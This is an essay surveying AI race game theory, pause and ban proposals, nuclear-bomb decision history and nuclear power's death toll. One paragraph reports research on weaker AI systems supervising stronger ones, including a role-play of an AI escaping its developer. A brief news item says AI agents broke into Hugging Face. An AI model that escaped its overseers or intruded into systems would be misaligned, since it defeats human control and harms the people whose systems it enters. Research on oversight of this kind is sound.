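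thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race as well as towards better practices, which is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. A company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent, which weakens the case for leading.

### Prisoners, drivers and hunters

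In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, three games that theorists use to study conflict. In each, two rivals choose whether to hold back or race, and neither can control what the other does.

Gan's numbers show how the games differ. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the AI is worth another 4, which goes to a country that races alone and is otherwise split equally. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and holding back lowers it by 0.2. In a catastrophe, both countries lose the value of survival and control, but these deductions still apply. There is a 10% chance of catastrophe even if both hold back. The table gives one country's average payoff. The first column uses Gan's risks, and the other two change only the risk of catastrophe when somebody races.

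| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if one races | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Risk if both race | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Rival holds back, you hold back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rival holds back, you race | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Rival races, you hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rival races, you race | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and score 1.0, when both could have scored 2.5 by holding back. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A country in this game does better by racing only if its rival holds back. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may go off alone after a rabbit. Here each country does best by doing what the other does.

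The game of chicken is a poor model if AGI itself is the danger. A driver who swerves survives, but a country that stops building AGI could still be destroyed if its rival's AGI goes wrong. The model would fit better if the danger came from the race, for example because competing countries took less care or went to war.

If a launch is equally dangerous whoever makes it, and a disaster would kill winner and loser alike, the type of game depends on the size of the risk. With Gan's numbers, it is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 34% and a stag hunt between 34% and 70%. Above 70%, racing is a mistake even against a rival who races, because the prize is too unlikely to justify the extra cost of racing.

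This is moderately good news, since two governments that both put the risk at 60% would only need to trust each other. But governments may disagree about the risk. One that believes it is 20% will want to race even if it is sure its rival will hold back.

### Launching too early

Tan works out how much AGI would have to be worth before a rival launched it. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of launching it, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each of two rivals. Assume that the winner takes everything. Launching first is then worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out. Each rival would rather go first whenever

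*V* > *I*/π.

A single planner acting for both would count the loss twice and launch only if

*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π.

Suppose a launch costs 1, each rival would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Rivals will launch once AGI is worth 1.25, but the planner would wait until it was worth 51.25. When AGI is worth between 1.25 and 26.25, even the rival that launches expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the planner's threshold would rise to 101.25, but the rivals' would stay at 1.25.

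The result is worse if each rival thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a company gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. It should then launch, even if AGI is worth nothing, to stop the rival from going first. That is sensible if the company is right about its rival's plans and safety, but the rival may equally believe that its own AGI is safer.

All this assumes that somebody will launch. If nobody does, both rivals get zero, which is better than launching anywhere in the suicide region. This is another stag hunt, in which a company that expected its rival to wait would wait too, and the size of the catastrophe would matter after all. Tan cites a RAND study that found cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first, but replies that the study covers rivals who haven't started racing. Tan argues that once a race is under way,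 each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Tan may be right, but expectations can change, especially if inspectors can check what the other side is doing.

Tan thinks inspections would help early on but could be dangerous near the end, when a country that learned its rival was about to finish might launch in a panic. The remedy is to make winning less valuable or launching more expensive. In the example, rivals would wait as long as the planner only if the loser got about 49% of the prize. A government could also require developers to post a large deposit, which they would lose if they launched without a safety certificate. To make developers as cautious as the planner, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from global ruin, which nobody could pay, but Tan thinks smaller deposits would still help.

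Tan also predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race by itself. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei called for a slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

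### Technologies that people held back

People who think AGI is avoidable point out that humanity has turned down other technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and most people find the idea repugnant. It also promised little profit and no military advantage, and most attempts to clone animals failed, so countries and companies gave up little by not pursuing it.

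Mirror life may be a closer parallel, because scientists gave it up before anyone could make it. The molecules of living things have a handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite hand. Immune systems might not recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, urged others not to create it without strong evidence that it would be safe. They were giving up fairly little, because mirror life was probably at least a decade away and researchers can still make drugs from mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. Refusing AGI might also mean giving up fairly little, if narrow AI could provide most of what people want from AGI.

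Biological weapons show that one country can refuse while another goes on. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous programme. The United States could withstand this cheating because it had nuclear weapons, and germs gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. A country that secretly built AGI might gain such an advantage.

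These cases show that a technology isn't inevitable just because it is possible, but the incentives to build AGI are far stronger, so they don't show that it can be stopped. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and governments expect AI to bring military power. Restraint is easier with AGI in one respect, because developers need huge numbers of scarce chips, whereas a biological weapons programme can fit into an ordinary-looking laboratory.

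### Banning it

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in Persuasion an international ban on developing superintelligence. It would rely on governments monitoring the few companies that make those advanced chips and the equipment for them, much as inspectors track nuclear materials. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, which use as much power as small cities. Countries in the agreement would enforce the ban at home and could use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

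Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to go inside. Miotti thinks better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Miotti also says it is in no country's interest for anyone to build a technology that could overpower every government. This is true of AI that nobody could control, but a government that expected to control the AI might disagree.

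The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence hasn't become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but it might slow them down, since they would have less American work to learn from.

### Slowing down alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and more time for alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable.

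The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. A delay by one company does little when its other research and its rivals' work continue. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, six weeks is quite a large sacrifice for so little extra time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check even this, because both the original date and the new one come from the company. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes that there was some delay. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, could help settle such questions. Altman has promised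 to let them into OpenAI too, so Anthropic's example has had some effect.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The companies would first have to agree on what to measure, but a shared limit would avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, because no company would fall behind by respecting it.

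Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes the AI Futures Project's larger disagreement with Amodei. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, they would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

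Gan's model gives some support to one country starting a pause alone. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But after 12 months the follower would overtake the leader. The figures also assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe, perhaps by disabling it. Without that assumption, even a joint pause of two years leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower still goes through its own dangerous period afterwards.

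Slowing down can also increase the risk. Gan tests a rule that would make the leader go slowly enough to keep its own monthly risk under a ceiling. The leader then slows most when its AI is already dangerous, so the follower catches up and the world has two dangerous programmes at once. The total risk rises from 80% to 97%.

### How long an agreement could last

A joint pause could last longer than 12 months, but each country would be tempted to cheat. In Gan's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a country that secretly races gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5. If its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both get 1.0. A 32% chance of being found out in time is enough to remove the temptation, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, no more than it would get by pausing.

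If the follower starts a secret programme when the pause begins, inspectors have 12 months to find it before the follower catches up. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a programme that starts later runs faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months of the pause, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

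Gan chose these values for illustration, and the date is very sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

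Cheating may also be less useful than the example assumes. If a follower cheated from the start of a three-year pause and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the follower would get ahead for a while, but the leader would still finish first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

If a race is extremely dangerous, threatening to restart it may not deter anyone from cheating on a pause. At the 80% risk in Gan's main scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, as in the game of chicken, and the rival would know this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly and so makes the threat more believable. With these risks, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

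The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Reed, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, thinks it reads a bit like a fairy tale, but says existing AI could support years of economic growth during a pause. Five years is much longer than the agreement lasts in any of Gan's examples. But the time available to catch a cheat shrinks in Gan's model only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited the supply of chips could last much longer. Under such a treaty, the two countries would have to accept fewer chips for ordinary customers too.

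## How did physicists decide whether to build the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

In the 1940s physicists also had to decide what to do about a dangerous technology that a rival might get first, and many of their reasons are on record. They built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. While working on it, they checked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. In 1949 the US government's main scientific advisers on nuclear weapons recommended against building a hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled them.

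### The race with Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, first tried to prevent a race to build the bomb. Early in 1939, just after the discovery of fission, he asked colleagues outside Germany not to publish results about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, who was studying chain reactions in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a bomb.

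Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940, when he needed only Fermi's cooperation rather than everyone's. He persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers got a discouraging result from impure graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

By then Szilard was also trying to get a bomb built. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that one might be possible. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), Einstein pointed out in his letters that the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker had close links to the German government, which suggested that Germany might already be working on a bomb.

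In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, argued for having an atomic bomb as a deterrent. They thought it would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But Germany might be building one, no shelter could protect large numbers of people, and the best defence would be to threaten to reply in kind. Their argument did not extend to using the bomb against a country without one, as the United States did when it dropped two on Japan in 1945.

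Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its physicists told the high command in 1942 that a uranium bomb might be possible, but they doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, and the money went into V-2 rockets, according to Nautilus. The Allies had no firm evidence of this until late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had faced almost no competition for more than two years, but its scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable given how little they knew.

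### Why nearly everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, only because he feared that Germany would build one. When he heard near the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was apparently the only scientist who left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

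Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the rival. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Four days after Rotblat sailed, an official committee recommended developing hydrogen bombs after the war, warning that such weapons might let an enemy decide a war in a single day. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it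 on Japan even then. Szilard was one of the few, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition probably never reached Truman.

Nobody seems to have agreed in advance on what would justify stopping. By the time the original reason for the project disappeared, it had factories, more than 100,000 workers and a nearly finished weapon, so the scientists would have needed a much stronger reason to abandon it than to continue. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Szilard's letter to Roosevelt supports this, because it helped to start the American programme. Rotblat's resignation suggests that a scientist has much less influence once a project is well under way, at least if nobody else leaves.

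In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for reasons that might also explain why people build superintelligence while believing it could destroy civilisation. One is that discoveries seem inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists in the Manhattan Project, realised in 1941 that some country would build a bomb, and he took sleeping pills every night for at least the next 28 years. Other reasons are fear of what an enemy will do and the prestige a powerful weapon gives a state.

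People also find it hard to believe in a catastrophe they can explain. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of research on radioactivity, said in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't expect this to happen. Tallarita read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, has been worrying friends about AI ever since, and admits the danger has not affected any major life choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, explained his colleagues' behaviour similarly, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*. He said they sincerely believe AI could kill everyone but haven't absorbed what that means, and that they are in a race.

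Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people are extremely likely to build it. The parallels with the atomic bomb are real, but a history of the people who built the bomb is bound to make it look inevitable. Somebody was probably going to discover fission in the 1930s or soon after, but building a bomb by 1945 took $2 billion and a government willing to spend it. German physicists knew about fission first and had much the same theory, yet Germany didn't build a bomb. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American design that spies had passed on, so the Manhattan Project also helped a rival build its own.

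### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of theorists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller wanted to use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world.

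Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the project's work in Chicago. Bethe meanwhile sat down with the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in an interview that Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reproduces. (Nautilus puts Oppenheimer's journey in July 1943. Bethe's date of 1942 fits better, since Galison and Bernstein also place the calculations at the Berkeley meeting.)

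Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot electrons give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is so transparent to it. The physicists compared the two rates at every temperature that might matter. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, and that all the energy released would stay in the air nearby.

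Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. The two were closest at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding atomic bomb, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, split about one kilogram of plutonium. In a fireball large enough to trap its own radiation, another effect would drain energy from the electrons and put the fire out.

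The report nevertheless ends by leaving open the distant possibility of some more complicated kind of burning and calling further work "highly desirable". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which said that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed. Häggström says the physicists and OpenAI both went ahead despite their doubts. The comparison is unfair to the physicists, because they wrote that sentence a year after the Trinity test. Their earlier calculations are less well documented, though Bethe said that Konopinski's work had settled the matter before the test.

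At Trinity, Bethe was completely certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but others were less sure. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected. According to Bethe, Compton was still worried years later because he had never seen the calculations.

### Three in a million

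Compton is famous for setting a limit on the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he had told her he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations gave slightly less. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that, with a world population of about 2.3 billion, a risk of three in a million was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths (2.3 billion × 0.000003 = 6,900).

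That may have seemed tolerable during the Second World War, which killed about that many people every six hours on average. If a bomb shortened the war by a day, it could have saved more lives than the risk would be expected to take, counting only people alive at the time. But if ten trillion people might live in the future, the lowest figure AI Impacts uses, the expected loss is 30 million lives. Compton himself apparently valued survival far above victory. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

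It is doubtful whether Compton ever set such a limit. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so some or all of the interview may never have taken place. AI Impacts thinks the limit is probably genuine because Compton lived for another three years and never disputed it, though silence is weak evidence. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure.

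Bethe rejected any such figure and thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. If the air always loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, the reaction cannot sustain itself.

He was right about the air. But someone deciding whether to allow the test also had to consider the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. In 1942 the same Berkeley group thought that an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid heavy hydrogen, which turned out to be very difficult. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly treated lithium-7, one of the ingredients, as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew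 died, as Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* recounts.

If good physicists make a serious mistake in even one calculation in a thousand, a single calculation can't justify a probability as low as three in a million. That takes independent checks and generous safety margins, and physicists had both for the ignition problem. In 1951 Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from the beginning, and Breit reached the same conclusion.

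Other scientists have proposed much stricter and much looser limits than Compton's. In 1999, when physicists were checking whether a new particle collider could destroy the earth, one group described a risk of two in a hundred million as safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this meant 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He suggested a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, has said he might accept a 2% risk from AI if it would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is almost 7,000 times Compton's limit. Häggström adds that if each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. (It would take 35.)

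Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, 0.38%, is more than 1,200 times Compton's limit. The 5% estimate from the large survey of AI researchers is nearly 17,000 times that limit.

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a calculation like the one physicists did before the Trinity test. He and his students call the result the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that a race to AGI ends with people losing control of the Earth. Tegmark estimates it at about 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

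The 90% presumably comes from the games in which Engels and colleagues tested whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. For a gap in ability that would let the stronger side win about ten out of eleven games of chess, they estimated that supervision would succeed 9.4% of the time in a role-play about an AI trying to escape from its developer, and 51.7% of the time in a debate game. The debate result would put the constant at about 48% instead. The researchers acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from a real one. Bethe could rule out ignition because he knew how fast hot air loses energy, and nobody has found an equally firm fact about AI.

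Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* treats the ignition calculations as a model for testing extreme claims about AI, and argues that people who warn of catastrophe need extraordinary evidence. The physicists did test the claim that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but Teller had only a possible mechanism when he raised it, and his colleagues thought they had to show that the bomb was safe. They kept working on the bomb in the meantime, which was harmless because only an explosion could have started the fire.

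The public had no say in any of this. AI Impacts says that people outside the project didn't know until many years later that the bomb's designers had feared it could ignite the air, but Bethe (1946) mentions "much public discussion" of that possibility. Both may be nearly right, if people had thought of the danger themselves without knowing that the designers had worried about it too.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

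The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. Teller and others called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), what to do. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and none supported a crash programme.

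They gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Its power would have no upper limit, because designers could keep adding cheap heavy hydrogen. The bomb also had no known peaceful use.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might harm the whole world, and that owning it would turn foreign opinion against the United States. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets succeeded and attacked, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs. They thought that by refusing to build the weapon, the United States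 might set an example that limited how destructive war could become.

Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the Super in stronger moral terms, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the president to say that starting to develop it would be wrong. But they proposed a weaker commitment, in which the American promise not to develop it would depend on a similar promise from the Soviet Union. They thought such an agreement might work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing one, and other countries could probably detect the test. They also thought American atomic bombs were enough to retaliate against anyone who broke the agreement.

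Geometry supports the claim that atomic bombs were enough. A blast spreads out in three dimensions, but a city is roughly flat, so the area destroyed grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy. A hydrogen bomb 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb would destroy about 100 times the area, so 100 atomic bombs could do as much damage. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949 and more than 1,000 by 1953. With hydrogen bombs, fewer aircraft would have to get through, but few cities were so big that destroying them would require one.

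The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb as quickly as the United States could, a less optimistic view than the committee's. Even so, the commissioners were divided three to two against building it, with David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth in the majority. Smyth pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

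Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling hydrogen bombs, and to build one if that failed. Dean argued that a public refusal to build it might give the Soviets a monopoly, would frighten America's allies and would have no good effect in Moscow. He also thought that a single weapon that could obliterate Moscow might deter the Soviets, even if a larger number of atomic bombs could do the same damage.

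Some leading physicists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, more than once. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported it during the war, turned against it late in 1945, came back to it in 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. Teller supported it throughout. He told Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, they could only delay it. Oppenheimer's and Fermi's reversals make more sense given that the Soviet test had changed the facts and that much of the earlier support had been for research, not a crash programme.

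### Truman's decision and the tests

On January 31, 1950, Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice but to proceed. He announced the decision the same day.

At the time, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design would probably fail, and in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, later explaining that the new design was "technically sweet". The government still took away his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

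The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, Mike, on November 1, 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons and destroyed an island, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The United States tested a design small enough to deliver in the Bravo test of March 1954, and the Soviets dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955.

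### Was the committee right?

The majority was wrong about how long the Soviet Union would take to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets had a partial one in less than four years and a full one in six. The majority's hope of setting an example also looks misplaced in hindsight. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, had started work on it in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the United States did, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

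The claim about retaliation has held up much better. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Suppose Truman had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 to start. The Americans took two years and nine months from his decision to Mike, so at the same pace they would have had a comparable device in May 1956, about six months after the first full Soviet bomb. They would have needed more time to make one they could deliver, but in the meantime they would have had well over 1,000 atomic bombs. Herbert York, a physicist who directed one of the American weapons laboratories, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s.

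This assumes that the Soviets would have worked at the same speed without an American programme to worry about, and that a temporary Soviet lead would have had no serious political effects. Dean's fear that allies would be frightened is hard to test. But the danger of waiting seems to have been much smaller than Truman supposed when he said that the United States had no choice.

Fermi and Rabi probably had the best proposal. The United States would have lost little if Stalin had refused, and if he had agreed and then cheated, his first test would have exposed him while the Americans could still retaliate and catch up. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged the government to postpone the Mike test and seek an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs. The government went ahead, so nobody found out whether the Soviets would have agreed.

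The United States could risk that experiment only because it would have survived if another country had built the weapon first. Frisch and Peierls had good reason to think that Britain might not, because in 1940 a country without an atomic bomb had no comparable weapon to retaliate with.

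## Has nuclear power been worth its cost and danger?

Nuclear power is easier to judge than nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how history would have gone without the bombs, but nuclear power stations have run alongside coal plants since the 1950s, so the two can be compared. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). (One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.) The association's *Global highlights for 2025* reports that this was 9% of the world's supply, down from around 17% in the mid-1990s. Nuclear output has grown since then, but demand for electricity has grown much faster.

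### Lives saved

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have produced each country's nuclear electricity, with about 95% of the total coming from coal and 5% from gas. They multiplied the electricity from each source by the deaths it causes per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, using rates of about 29 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The rates for coal and gas could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, so the true total could be under half a million or over seven million.

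The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that coal would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the same method would give only about 180,000 deaths prevented. Kharecha and Hansen argue that coal is the better comparison because most reactors date from before 1990, when gas plants suited to running around the clock weren't yet available. Wind, solar and other renewables apart from hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity even in the 2000s.

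Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) object in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that renewables and energy efficiency can do more in the near term, that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with more risk of spreading nuclear weapons, and that the estimates of cancer from radiation are flawed. Kharecha and Hansen reply in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from 8.5% to over 70% in the ten years to 1987. Nobody was building wind or solar power nearly that fast in the 1980s.

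The objection about renewables is much stronger when applied to the future than to the past. At typical death rates, generating 2025's nuclear electricity from coal would kill about 68,000 people a year, and from gas about 8,000. Wind or solar power would kill about as few as the reactors do. So a new reactor saves many lives if it replaces a coal plant but hardly any if it replaces a solar farm.

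### Counting the dead

Those death rates come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*:

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The order of the last three means very little. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes the fossil-fuel rates from a 2007 study, those for wind and solar from a 2016 study of accidents, and the nuclear rate from the organisation's own estimate. Nuclear power's death rate is far lower than coal's, but the size of the gap depends partly on how many people one thinks Chernobyl killed.

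The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. A UN scientific committee, whose findings Kharecha and Hansen cite, could firmly attribute 43 deaths to its radiation by 2006. The dead were 28 plant staff and emergency workers and 15 people who had developed thyroid cancer. Every larger number is a projection. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, projected about 27,000 worldwide.

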